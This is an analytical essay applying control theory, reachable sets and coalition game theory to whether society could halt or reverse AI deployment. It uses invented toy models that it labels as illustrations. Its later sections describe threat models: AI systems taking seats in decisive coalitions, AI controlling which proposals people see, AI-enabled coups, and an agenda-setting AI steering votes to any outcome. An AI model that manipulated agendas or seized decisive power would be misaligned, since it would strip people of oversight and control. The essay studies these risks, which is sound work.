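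Society has two management options, which it can combine or switch on and off. Low growth cuts β to 1.5%. Energy transition halves the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, through taxes on fossil fuels or subsidies for renewables. If society uses neither option, the present state drifts towards a fossil economy, as *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) notes about the same model. That economy settles at A = 350, just over the limit, with an output of $48 trillion.

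The model has a shelter, where S is so large that renewables displace fossil fuels without help, and a thin glade next to it. It also has a backwater, where even the strongest available tax or subsidy can't make renewables competitive. People there can stay within both limits by restraining growth, but using the low-growth option permanently would restrain it too much and reduce output to $24 trillion. If they switch the option on and off so that β averages 2.7%, the economy settles at A = 315 and an output of about $44 trillion. Climate damage then cancels the remaining growth, so the economy stays the same size and burns fossil fuels forever.

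Kittel and colleagues calculated that the present state lies in a "lake", where society must choose between two paths before a deadline. In their model, society could push the energy transition and reach a "shelter", where it would stay within both limits without further management, but it would break one limit on the way. It could instead restrain growth and respect both limits throughout, but it would then depend on management forever.

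Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*. They trained a program to choose among the options by trial and error, and it found routes from the present state to the shelter that never broke a limit. The present would then be in a glade, with no dilemma. Neither option alone was enough at the start, so the successful routes combined the two and later relied mainly on the energy transition. The timing of that change was crucial.

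The learned routes are better evidence than the computed regions. Kittel and colleagues computed the regions on a grid of sample states, and they acknowledge that their classification of the present state depends on how fine the grid is. Their method also approximates capture basins from the inside, so it can leave out states that belong to them. One working route proves that a target is reachable, but proving it unreachable requires ruling out every route, and a coarse search can miss some.

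It is also hard to confirm that a route stays within the limits forever. In a larger model, Strnad and colleagues ran simulations of up to 500 years because some that seemed to have settled broke a limit much later. Early in training, the program often took no action between years 20 and 60. This looked harmless for decades, but carbon passed its limit after year 100.

The regions change with the strength of the management options, sometimes abruptly. If society could reduce β only to 2.96% instead of 1.5%, eddies would replace the backwater, and people there would have to break the limits repeatedly. A stronger energy-transition option makes the glade larger. These results are not a forecast for the real climate, since the model is deliberately crude and has a single decision-maker choosing for the whole world.

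### Sen's capability set

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed judging people's freedom by a similar set. A person's *capability set* contains every combination of things the person could do or be, such as being well nourished, having a job and taking part in public life. Sen contrasts someone who fasts with someone who starves. They may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could eat more, and Sen argues that an assessment of their lives should include this difference.

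The contrast applies to societies too. One country might keep expanding its use of AI because its people like the results, and another because its people can't stop. Their statistics could be identical for years, because the first country could stop but hasn't.

Sen's capability set describes one person's options, though, and those depend on what everyone else does. If a rival firm has a single vacancy, any one employee may be free to move there, but the whole staff can't. So adding up the capability sets of a society's members doesn't give the society's reachable set.

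Sen also cares about how good the options are. Adding a terrible option to someone's set doesn't obviously make that person freer. The reachable set contains terrible states as well as good ones, and a country that acquires nuclear weapons enlarges the set by making its own destruction reachable. Counting reachable states would therefore be a poor measure of freedom, and measures of power built on such counts have the same problem.

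Still, options that nobody wants today can be worth keeping. Heitzig and colleagues describe a *port dilemma*, a choice between two places where the more attractive one gives access to fewer other places. They note that flexibility is especially valuable when people are unsure what they will want later. People who are content with their society's present use of AI might accept some disadvantages to keep it reversible, in case they change their minds.

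## How a society can follow every small shift and still be unable to halt

It is easy to model a society that responds to every small change in what its people want and still cannot halt AI. Two single-equation models produce this result in different ways. Their numbers are invented, so they illustrate how it could happen but do not predict whether it will.

In both models, x is AI activity, the amount of AI the society deploys, in arbitrary units, and time is in years. Collective effort u is opposition to AI and runs from 0 to a ceiling of 1. It rises with people's wish for less AI until it reaches the ceiling.

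The two models can represent two of the three kinds of halt. The first is an end to growth in deployment, when dx/dt falls to zero. The second is a return to an earlier level of deployment, x, with zero activity as the extreme case. Neither model can represent the third, a halt to training stronger frontier models, because it concerns a quantity they don't include.

### Growth that compounds

Model one is

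dx/dt = 0.5x − u.

Without opposition, AI activity grows by about 65% a year, in proportion to its size, because each new deployment helps bring about more. Opposition can remove at most 1 unit a year, however large AI has become, because people have no more votes or working days to withhold than before. Everything that follows depends on this mismatch.

To solve the equation for a constant u, let y = x − 2u. Then dy/dt = 0.5x − u = 0.5y, so y grows by a factor of e^(0.5T) over T years. Putting x back in gives

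x(T) = x₀e^(0.5T) − 2u(e^(0.5T) − 1),

where x₀ is activity at the start. The first term is the level that activity would reach without opposition, and the second is how much opposition takes off it. The derivative with respect to u is the local responsiveness:

∂x(T)/∂u = −2(e^(0.5T) − 1).

Its size is 1.3 after one year and 3.4 after two. It does not depend on the starting level x₀, so a slight rise in opposition lowers later activity by the same amount whether a society starts with little AI or a lot.

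| Opposition over two years | Activity afterwards, starting from 1.5 | Activity afterwards, starting from 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.08 | 8.15 |
| 0.1 | 3.73 | 7.81 |
| 0.2 | 3.39 | 7.47 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 4.72 |

In both societies, each extra 0.1 of opposition lowers AI activity by about 0.34. Only the last row shows that their prospects differ. In the society that starts at 1.5, full opposition shrinks activity and brings it to zero after 2.8 years. In the society that starts at 3, activity still rises to 4.7 after two years of full opposition. That is far below the 8.2 it would have reached unopposed, but over 50% above its starting level.

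Under full opposition, dx/dt is 0.5x − 1, which is negative when x is below 2 and positive when it is above 2. From a starting level x₀ below 2, bringing deployment to zero takes 2 ln(2/(2 − x₀)) years, which is 1.4 years from a level of 1, 2.8 from 1.5 and 6 from 1.9. Above 2, deployment grows faster each year despite the strongest opposition people can mount, so they can neither stop its growth nor return it to an earlier level.

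A society at 1.5 that doesn't oppose AI crosses the line at 2 in about seven months. A researcher who measured its local responsiveness every month would get the same figure before and after the crossing. Measuring the effect of a little opposition as a percentage of total activity would not help much, because that percentage shrinks smoothly as activity grows, with no abrupt change at 2.

The society looks even more responsive over longer horizons. Over ten years, the size of the derivative is 295. If AI activity starts at 3, opposition of 0.1 lowers it ten years later by 29 units, nearly ten times its starting level, but activity still climbs to 416. A system accelerating away from its present state magnifies small pushes, including those meant to slow it.

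The line at 2 is a case of a general result that Azmi, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2021) prove in *Saturated Feedback Stabilizability to Trajectories for the Schlögl Parabolic Equation*. Suppose a quantity grows at rate k when left alone, and a controller can push against it with a force of at most C. Once the quantity exceeds C/k, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. With no limit on the force, the controller could bring the quantity back from any level by pushing harder the larger it got. In model one, k is 0.5 and C is 1, so the line is at 2. Doubling C would move the line to 4, and unopposed growth takes the quantity from 2 to 4 in 1.4 years.

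### Growth that levels off

No technology grows for ever, since it eventually runs short of users, electricity or useful things to do. Model two adds a limit:

dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x/10) − u.

At low levels of activity, this model behaves much like model one, but unopposed growth slows as activity rises and stops at 10. Suppose the society has already reached that level. Deployment has stopped growing without opposition, and the remaining question is whether people could return it to an earlier level.

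Under constant opposition, activity settles where growth and opposition balance. Setting dx/dt to zero gives x² − 10x + 20u = 0, and the upper solution is

x = 5 + √(25 − 20u).

| Opposition | Level at which activity settles |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 7.2 |

This society follows its people's wishes closely. Opposition of 0.1 eventually lowers activity by 0.2, and about nine-tenths of the fall comes within five years. If people change their minds, activity goes back up. The response gets stronger as opposition nears its ceiling of 1, and the step from 0.9 to 1 lowers activity by twice as much as the step from 0 to 0.1. But opposition can't rise any further, so activity that starts above 7.2 can't fall below that level, even if people want much less AI.

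Local responsiveness does drop to zero at the ceiling, but a society that has never pushed that hard has had no occasion to notice.

Getting rid of AI altogether would take opposition above u = 1.25. Growth is fastest at x = 5, where it adds 1.25 units a year, so stronger opposition exceeds growth at every level and activity falls to zero. Extending the initial slope, a fall of 2 for each unit of opposition, would wrongly put the requirement at u = 5. The slope therefore overstates what people can reach now, and greatly overstates the effort they would need to reach zero. A society that believed the estimate might give up when it needed only slightly more than 25% extra effort.

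It would also need patience. From a level of 10, the time to reach zero is (40/c) × arctan(5/c) years, with c = √(20u − 25). That is about 55 years with opposition of 1.3 and about nine with opposition of 2. Activity spends 31 of the 55 years between 6 and 4, where opposition barely exceeds growth. People who judged the campaign in its third decade would see almost no progress and might well call it off, even though it would succeed if continued.

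The extra effort is needed for only part of the reduction. The balance equation also has a lower solution, 5 − √(25 − 20u), which is 2.8 at full opposition. Below that level, there is so little AI that its growth is again weaker than an opposition of 1. A society that had reached 7.2 and somehow managed an opposition of 2 for about five and a half years could then complete the reduction with its normally available effort.

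### Every unreachable halt needs a barrier

Local responsiveness doesn't guarantee reach, but a stronger local property can. A society is locally controllable at a state if it can move from there to every nearby state. *Local Controllability Does Imply Global Controllability* (Boscain, Cannarsa and colleagues, 2021) proves that a system with this property at every state can get from any state to any other, provided its states form a single connected space. The theorem allows any set of permitted efforts, so it covers societies with an effort ceiling. Kevin Grasse had established it earlier through two separate results, and the 2021 paper gives a self-contained proof.

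The theorem is less obvious than it may sound, because small steps might keep shrinking and never add up to the required distance. Being able to reach a neighbouring state also doesn't imply being able to return from it. The proof deals with these problems in three stages.

The proof first shows that a society starting from any state A can get arbitrarily close to every other state. If it can get arbitrarily close to some state Y, it can also get arbitrarily close to every state in Y's immediate surroundings. This is because local controllability lets a society at Y reach all of those states, and a society that starts very near Y and applies the same efforts ends up very near the same states. The region that the society can approach from A therefore includes the immediate surroundings of each state in it. The region also includes every state it comes arbitrarily close to. In a connected space,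 a nonempty region with both properties must be the whole space.

The next stage is to show that a society that has moved from A to B can return to A. From B it can reach all nearby states, including those it passed through just before it arrived. From these it can reach slightly earlier ones, and so on back towards A. This retreat could stall at some state Z, with each step back shorter than the last. Boscain and colleagues rule this out by constructing a whole region of states from which the society could get to Z. By the first stage, the society can get from B as close as it likes to any state, so it can enter that region and go on to Z, which means the retreat can't have stalled there.

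Two states are in the same group if the society can get from one to the other. Each state belongs to exactly one group, because whenever the society can get from one state to another, it can also get back. Local controllability means that each group also includes all the states immediately around its members. A connected space can't be divided into several such groups, so there is only one, and the society can get from any state to any other.

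The theorem implies that if a society can never get from its present state to some outcome, however long it tries, then local controllability must fail at one or more states, called barriers here. Anyone who argues that a halt is permanently out of reach should therefore be able to say roughly where a barrier is and why society can't move freely there.

In model two, the barrier lies between 2.8 and 7.2. AI activity there grows by more than 1 unit a year, so it rises whatever people do. Below 2.8, and again between 7.2 and 10, people can move it both up and down. The exception is zero, where no AI is left to grow and the model has no way to restart it. A society that starts at 1 and does not oppose AI enters the barrier after two and a half years and leaves it at the top almost four years later. It can then stop the growth again, but it can no longer return to any level below 7.2.

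Opposition inside the barrier still slows the growth of activity. From a level of 4, activity reaches 7 in two and a half years without opposition and in about 17 years with full opposition. The extra years could matter a great deal if people used them to find a way to push harder.

Model one has a barrier that starts at 2 and never ends. A society at 3 can hold growth down to 0.5 units a year or let it run at 1.5. Two years later it can be anywhere between 4.7 and 8.2, but it can't be at 2.9, or even still at 3. This is local responsiveness without local controllability. The society's choices lead to very different futures, but local controllability also requires that some of those futures lie below its current level.

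Low ceilings are not the only source of barriers. Liu and Barabási give an example with two variables and no limit on effort at all:

dx₁/dt = x₂², dx₂/dt = u.

People can raise or lower x₂ freely, but x₁ can never fall, because its rate of change is a square and so is never negative. They can still reach a broad region of states, a property control theorists call *accessibility*, but every state in that region has an x₁ at least as high as the present one. Published knowledge of how to build AI may resemble x₁, because research adds to it and stopping research only prevents further additions. If a barrier arises this way, greater effort will not remove it.

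Mathematicians call the regions on either side of a barrier *control sets*. Colonius, Santana and Setti (2022), in *Control Sets for Affine Systems, Spectral Properties and Projective Spaces*, define a control set as a largest possible region within which a system can get from any state to any other, or at least arbitrarily close to it. An *invariant* control set is one that the system can't leave. In model two, the levels between 0 and 2.8 form a control set that society can leave, and those from 7.2 to 10 form an invariant one. *Invariance Entropy of Hyperbolic Control Sets* (2014) notes a *no-return property*: a path that leaves a control set that has any width never re-enters it. If it could, the states along the detour would already belong to the set.

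The theorem sets no limit on how long it takes to reach a target. Between 0 and 2 in model one, society can move activity in either direction, but getting from 1.9 to zero takes six years, so a society that allows itself three will fail even though no barrier blocks it. Even very close targets can take a long time to reach. *Global and Local Controllability* (Mello and Santos, 2014) describes a point that circles a centre at a fixed speed, while its controller can only move it inwards or outwards. To reach a place slightly further out in the same direction from the centre, the point must complete a full circle, however short the distance.

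### What the effort ceiling changes

Without a ceiling on effort, local tests would be much more informative, at least for linear systems. In a linear system, doubling both the starting state and the effort doubles every later state. Mello and Santos use this to prove that if such a system can return to its resting state from nearby, it can return from anywhere. In model one, opposition of 1 brings activity from 1.5 to zero in 2.8 years, so opposition of 10 would bring it from 15 to zero in the same time. The argument fails when there is a ceiling, because opposition can't be scaled up this way.

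*Null Controllability* (Hu and Lin, 2001), a chapter on machines with limited motors, explains that a linear system that could reach any state with unlimited inputs may be unable to return to rest from some states once its inputs are limited. Engineers then have to work out the capture basin of the resting state, which is the set of states from which the system can return to rest. In model one, the capture basin of zero activity is every level below 2.

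In some linear systems, a limit on effort slows control but does not prevent it. *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls* (Sussmann, Sontag and Yang, 1994) shows that limited effort can settle a system from every starting state if unlimited effort can do so and nothing in the system grows exponentially when left alone (technically, no eigenvalue has a positive real part). For instance, if a society had 3 units of AI activity that stayed constant unless someone pushed on it, opposition of 0.1 units a year would remove it all in 30 years.

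On this account, what matters most about AI is whether its spread reinforces itself, and the amount of AI matters mainly in combination with that. Mironchenko, Prieur and Wirth (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* for a system with infinitely many variables, heat spreading along a rod that also generates heat. Limited controls can steady the rod's temperature only from some starting states, but this restriction applies only to the few heat patterns that grow when left alone. The patterns that die out can start at any size. If societies are at all like this, the reach of collective effort would depend on a few self-reinforcing processes, such as firms adopting AI because their competitors have, and much of the rest of the industry would matter less.

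Halting is more feasible when growth limits itself. Azmi and colleagues studied a chemical reaction with two stable resting states and an unstable one between them. Large deviations shrink without help, as they do above 10 in model two. They prove that, with a high enough finite ceiling, the reaction can be steered from any starting state onto any course it could have followed naturally. In model two, a ceiling above 1.25 is enough to bring activity to zero from any starting state, whereas no finite ceiling is enough in model one.

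Their simulations also suggest that a better control method can partly make up for a lower limit on how hard the controller can push. In one test, the reaction began in the lower stable state, and the controller had to move it onto a course that began in the upper one. A simple rule that pushed in proportion to the remaining distance, up to the limit, succeeded when the limit was about 4.5 but failed at 2.7. A method that repeatedly planned a short way ahead succeeded at 2.7. Both failed at 1.6, though a better method might have succeeded.

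### Nearby targets and long detours

A society with no effort ceiling, and no barrier anywhere, could still find small changes surprisingly difficult. Sun and Motter (2013) show why in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*. They study linear networks in which a controller can act directly on only some of the parts. Their simplest example has two:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₁.

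The controller acts directly on x₁ and influences x₂ only through it. Suppose that x₂ is the number of AI systems in use and x₁ is the rate at which that number is rising. To end up with slightly fewer systems, people must first stop the growth and then reverse it. If the target includes the original growth rate, they must then restart the growth. They have to do all this whether they want one system fewer or a thousand. The initial growth rate determines the length of the detour.

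Liu and Barabási report Sun and Motter's proof that almost every state has neighbours like this. Sun and Motter also measured the detours in random networks of 100 parts. The paths that took the least effort stayed about the same length as the target moved closer, but grew longer when the controller could act on fewer parts. With direct control of 15 of the 100 parts, path lengths reached about 100,000 units for targets a hundredth of a unit away.

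Sun and Motter also found that the inputs needed to steer such a network can be hard to compute, even though in theory acting on a single part is enough. They calculated the inputs with the standard formula and counted an attempt as successful if the network ended up within a millionth of a unit of its target. Every attempt failed when they controlled few parts, but the success rate jumped to nearly 100% when the share of controlled parts passed roughly 20%. Below that point, the formula magnifies tiny rounding errors until the answer is unusable. Calculating with more digits hardly helps, because the magnification grows exponentially as the number of controlled parts falls. It made little difference whether they controlled the best-connected parts or the least-connected ones.

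The detours seem more relevant to societies than the failed calculations. Sun and Motter's inputs follow a plan fixed in advance, and Liu and Barabási point out that engineers rarely steer this way because such plans are very sensitive to noise. Engineers prefer feedback, which corrects errors as they appear, and societies can do the same by amending laws that don't work. But no society knows its own equations, let alone to sixteen digits, and the longest detours in Sun and Motter's networks tended to occur where the calculations failed. A parliament could hardly follow such a route, because it works only if people get every step right.

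Detours can also achieve outcomes that small tests would suggest are impossible. Liu and Barabási use the example of a stationary car with its wheels straight. A driver can shift it sideways into a tight parking space by steering, driving forward, steering the other way and reversing. But a linear approximation of its movement, which is what small tests would reveal, implies that no combination of steering and driving can do this. A society may have similar indirect routes. A campaign to cap computing power might fail by itself because a government can't cap what it can't locate, but a law that made firms register their chips could make a later cap possible.

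### Assumptions that a society may break

The theorem of Boscain and colleagues requires local controllability at every state, but a society can test only the states it passes through. In model two, people whose society rests at 9 can freely raise or lower AI activity. They would conclude from experience that they are in control, and at 9 they would be right, but the barrier begins at 7.2. Boscain and colleagues add that checkable conditions are hard to find even when the equations are known, and that the available ones usually apply only at resting points.

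The theorem also assumes that the system moves continuously through a continuous range of states. Much of politics doesn't work this way. A treaty is either in force or not, and a court can strike down a law in an afternoon. A society that can make small adjustments within each of two legal regimes may still be unable to move from one regime to the other. But a sudden jump might also carry a society across a barrier. In model two, a financial crash or a war that wiped out four and a half units of AI activity would take a society from 7.2 to just under 2.8. Full opposition could then bring activity to zero, provided that people applied it immediately, before activity grew back above the threshold. A series of small shocks would not work, because activity would recover between them.

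In both models, the rule of growth never changes. If growth sped up, a barrier could appear at a level where people had moved freely the year before. The barrier could also disappear if AI became less profitable.

The ceiling may change too, and model two is very sensitive to it.

| Effort ceiling | Levels at which activity can only rise |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| 1 | 2.8 to 7.2 |
| 1.2 | 4 to 6 |
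| Above 1.25 | None |

We could tell whether this society could get rid of AI only if we knew its maximum effort to within about 20%. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that in a society that has never tried its hardest. In model one, a higher maximum effort moves the barrier but never removes it, so for large changes in the maximum, it matters more which of the two growth rules is closer to the truth.

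Finally, in both models, opposition is a single quantity that people can set anywhere between 0 and 1. Actual opposition comes from voters, workers, firms and governments who want different things, so their efforts may cancel out.

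## Reachable by whom: single actors, coalitions and everyone together

In both growth models, opposition is a single number that somebody sets, but in a real society nobody sets it. Suppose instead that three blocs of countries supply the opposition in model two, where AI activity levels off at 10 units if unopposed and eliminating it requires opposition above 1.25. Two large blocs can each supply up to 0.5, and a small bloc up to 0.4. Together, all three can apply 1.4, which brings activity from 10 to zero in about 29 years. The two large blocs alone can apply only 1, and the small bloc with one large partner only 0.9. The blocs can therefore eliminate AI only if all three take part, so each holds a veto over elimination.

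Everyone acting together could reach zero, but no smaller coalition could force it. Whether zero would actually happen if all three blocs wanted it depends on whether they have some way to agree and to keep each other to the agreement.

A claim about reach must also say how the others respond. Suppose the two large blocs oppose AI as hard as they can.

| What the small bloc does | Where activity settles |
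| --- | --- |
| Opposes AI with full effort | 0 |
| Nothing | 7.2 |
| Promotes AI as hard as it could have opposed it | 8.6 |

The vetoes eventually expire. If the small bloc drops out after 20 years, when activity has fallen to 4.1, activity climbs back towards 7.2. After about 25 years, activity has fallen below 2.8, and the two large blocs can complete the reduction by themselves as long as the small one stays neutral. An agreement between the blocs would have to last for most of those 29 years, through many changes of government.

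### What a coalition can guarantee

Game theorists describe this kind of power with an *effectivity function*, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced in 1982 to study voting in committees. For each coalition S, it lists the sets of outcomes within which S can keep the result. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) sets out,

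E(S) = {X : S has a joint strategy that keeps the outcome within X, whatever everyone else does}.

This measure is cautious because the coalition's strategy must work against the worst response from outsiders. If the small bloc can promote AI, the two large blocs can guarantee only that activity settles at or below 8.6. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) uses a more generous version, in which outsiders keep doing what they were already doing. Under that version, the large blocs can get activity down to 7.2 if the small bloc was doing nothing.

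The encyclopedia's main example is the Council of the European Economic Community, as the Treaty of Rome set it up in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 votes. The three large countries could decide any such proposal by themselves, and the other three together could neither pass nor block one. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so any group of them had either at least 12 votes without Luxembourg or at most 11 with it.

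For measures that the Commission had not proposed, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries. Luxembourg had one vote under both rules, but under this one it could be the fourth country that France, Germany and Italy needed.

Being unable to bring something about is also different from having no power over it. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, distinguishes four positions that a coalition can be in:

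| Position | Can force the outcome | Can force its opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full control | Yes | Yes |
| Positive determination | Yes | No |
| Adverse determination | No | Yes |
| Full inability | No | No |

The three blocs together have full control over whether AI is eliminated. Each bloc alone has adverse determination, because it can't eliminate AI but can withhold its effort and so ensure that AI survives.

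The small bloc matters less if the goal is only to bring activity below 7.5. Suppose blocs can oppose AI or stay neutral, but not promote it. The two large blocs can bring activity down to 7.2 by themselves, so the small bloc can't stop them. It also can't reach the goal alone or with one large bloc, since the two together only bring activity down to 7.6. A complete phase-out therefore requires the small bloc, but its choice doesn't affect whether this more moderate goal is met. Each large bloc can veto both.

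### A deadlock that everyone wants to end

Existing institutions may fail to deliver an outcome that everyone wants and could reach together. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, the six countries vote on how many million euros to spend on border protection. They favour different amounts, but each prefers any agreement to none. France, Belgium and Luxembourg cast their seven votes for 5 million. Italy and the Netherlands cast their six for 10 million, and Germany casts its four for 1 million, so no amount gets the 12 votes it needs.

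No country can end the deadlock by changing its own vote. If either Germany or Italy switched to 5 million, that amount would have 11 votes, which is not enough to pass, but if both switched, it would have 15 and pass. A researcher who tested the countries one at a time would conclude that their votes had no effect on the outcome.

The three blocs could get stuck in the same way. A large bloc that opposed AI on its own would reduce activity from 10 to 8.9. If that reduction doesn't justify the burden on the bloc, the blocs will wait for each other. Activity then stays at 10, even though all three would gladly bear their share of the burden of a complete phase-out.

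### Separate controllers

Coordination can fail even when nobody disagrees, because the people who can act may lack information that others have. In model one, where dx/dt = 0.5x − u, a regulator who wants to hold activity at 3 units needs opposition of 1.5 (ignoring the effort ceiling for now). If activity actually starts at 3.1 and opposition stays at 1.5, the error of 0.1 grows by about 65% a year, reaching 0.7 after four years and 15 after ten. The regulator has the power to correct the error but doesn't see the figures that show it, which are held by a statistics office with no power to act.

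The error grows at the same rate whatever rules the two bodies follow. A single body with both the figures and the power could add one unit of opposition for every unit of error, and the error would then shrink by about 39% a year.

Control theorists call the growth rate of 0.5 in this example a *decentralised fixed mode*, an idea from Wang and Davison (1973), in *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*. A mode is a pattern of behaviour that grows or dies away at its own rate. It is fixed if separate controllers, each responding only to what it can measure, can't change that rate. Suppose that a linear system's drift is given by the matrix A, and that Bᵢ describes what controller i can act on, Cᵢ what it can see and Kᵢ the rule it follows. Then λ is a fixed mode if it is an eigenvalue of

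A + B₁K₁C₁ + B₂K₂C₂ + …

for every choice of the rules Kᵢ. In the example, A is 0.5. The regulator's C is zero because it sees nothing, and the statistics office's B is zero because it can't act. The sum is 0.5 whatever the rules are.

Wang and Davison found that separate controllers can stabilize a system exactly when all its fixed modes die away on their own. *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2017) supplies a difficult step missing from their proofs. Controllers with memory still can't move a fixed mode, but they can move every other mode arbitrarily close to any chosen value. Alavian and Rotkowitz also show that when a central controller has all the measurements, the only fixed modes are those it can't affect or can't observe.

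The usual way around the limit is for controllers to exchange information, an option noted in *Distributed Observer and Controller Design for Linear Systems* (Cao and Yin, 2025). In the example, the statistics office would only have to publish its figures. Park and Sahai argue that separate controllers already communicate through the system when one moves something another can see, and that the limit on control comes from a limit on this communication.

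The definition of a fixed mode assumes linear rules that never change, and Saberi, Stoorvogel and Sannuti (2004), in *Decentralized control with input saturation*, point out that separate controllers can shift some of these modes if their rules vary over time, as laws often do. But the same paper shows that communication can't overcome an effort ceiling, because a growing mode has a point of no return, like the line at 2 in model one. Sharing information helps a society use all the effort it has, but the total may still be too small.

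### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux (2026) of the policy institute RAND use coalitions to describe how people could lose influence to AI. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

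They describe three ways AI could erode human influence. Organisations may remove people from decisions, AI systems may join the groups that decide, or AI systems may control which options people can consider. A hypothetical nine-person planning committee that decides by majority vote shows how these differ.

| Change to the committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | How many are all human |
| --- | --- | --- |
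| None | 126 groups of five | 126 |
| Four people leave and nobody replaces them | 10 groups of three | 10 |
| AI systems take over four of the nine seats | 126 groups of five | 1 |
| An AI system chooses which proposals reach the nine people | 126 groups of five | 126 |

The last row looks the same as the first because counting votes doesn't detect control of the agenda. To detect it, the metrics would have to count whoever selects the proposals as a member of the coalition. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. He suggests watching trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, and his team is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

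The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. AI systems would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

All three reasons depend on AI being in the coalition. Having only one minimal coalition isn't necessarily bad. There would be only one if every decision required the consent of every citizen, just as there is only one in a dictatorship, but the first would include the whole population and the second has a single member. Moon and Boudreaux's measures of size and composition therefore matter more than the number of coalitions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how the size could fall. If AI systems did the work of strikers and even of a ruler's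 own supporters, a very small group could hold on to power.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government and the military. If every decisive coalition had to include people, people acting together could block any new decision. That power is valuable, but it may not help them halt AI, because much of AI's spread comes from separate purchases by firms and households, not from a collective decision that people could block. Stopping that spread would require a coalition that can make new rules, which gets harder as more people have to consent to them.

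### Gridlock and sudden revolt

Conversely, a society can combine low local responsiveness with wide reach. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis examined systems in which several people or institutions must all agree before policy can change. Suppose that three such veto players want minimum wages of $10, $12 and $15, and the present minimum is $11. Any increase is worse for the first player and any cut is worse for the other two, so the minimum stays at $11. If all three come to want 50 cents more, it still doesn't change, so local responsiveness is zero. But if they all come to want $3 more, even the player who wants the lowest minimum wants $13, and they can raise it at once.

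Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the US Congress. In a simple example, the 100 senators are lined up from left to right, and the president is well to the right. Moving a policy to the right takes 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so it needs the support of the 41st senator from the left. Moving it to the left takes a two-thirds majority to override the president's veto, so it needs the 67th. Any policy between these two senators stays where it is. An election that moves every senator slightly leaves most of these policies unchanged, but a large enough shift in opinion can allow many of them to change at once.

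Protest can be just as unresponsive, and then change much faster. In a 1978 article on threshold models, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. One person needs nobody else to start, another needs one rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the next follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though a survey would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

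The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Many people had hidden their opposition, so neither the governments nor their opponents knew how many would join a protest once it began. Similarly, weak opposition to AI today doesn't prove that opposition would stay weak. Threshold models explain how collective effort could rise suddenly towards its maximum, but not how large that maximum is.

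### Majority votes that can lead anywhere

Veto players make policy hard to move, but without them majority voting can make it too easy to move. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when policies differ in more than one respect, a series of majority votes can generally lead from any policy to any other. The exception is the rare case where some policy can't lose a majority vote to any alternative.

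Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat share 100 units of money and each votes for whichever of two proposals gives them more.

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cat | Who votes for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First change | 34 | 34 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| Second change | 35 | 0 | 1 | Ann and Cat |
| Third change | 0 | 1 | 2 | Ben and Cat |

After three votes, each with a two-thirds majority, 97 units are gone and all three voters are much worse off. They would now all vote to return to the starting point. If any one of them had held a veto, the series would have ended at the first proposal that hurt that person.

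The example assumes that voters don't look ahead and that someone else chooses the proposals. Real legislatures seldom move from outcome to outcome like this, partly because committees and procedural rules restrict what can come to a vote. But in the example, whoever sets the agenda has most of the power, because the majority gets its choice in each vote but voters have no say over where the series ends. This is the extreme case of Moon and Boudreaux's third mechanism. An AI system that chose the proposals could lead a committee to almost any outcome without changing how anyone votes.

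### Whether an uncoordinated wish counts

One might object that "everyone together" isn't a real agent, so there is no point in asking what it could reach. On this view, a wish that people can't coordinate on is only a collection of private wishes. The votes of Ann, Ben and Cat give this objection some support. A majority prefers each proposal to the one before it, yet everyone prefers the starting point to the last proposal, so what the majority wants is undefined until someone fixes the order of voting.

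But the six countries in the border vote do share a wish, because each prefers any agreement to none, whether or not they manage to coordinate. To get an agreement, they need to talk to each other, whereas two large blocs trying to eliminate AI without the third would fail however well they talked. Without the idea of what everyone could do together, we would have to describe both groups simply as unable to get what they want.

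The reply works best when nearly everyone prefers a particular outcome to the one they are getting. It is weaker when a majority in a poll supports something vague. For example, a majority that wants to "stop AI" might be split among the three kinds of halt, with no majority for any of them.

Even when everyone clearly wants the same outcome, they need time to coordinate, and that time counts towards the horizon. The three blocs can eliminate AI within 35 years if they start now, but not if they spend the first ten years negotiating.

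## How AI could shrink the reachable set while daily responsiveness stays high

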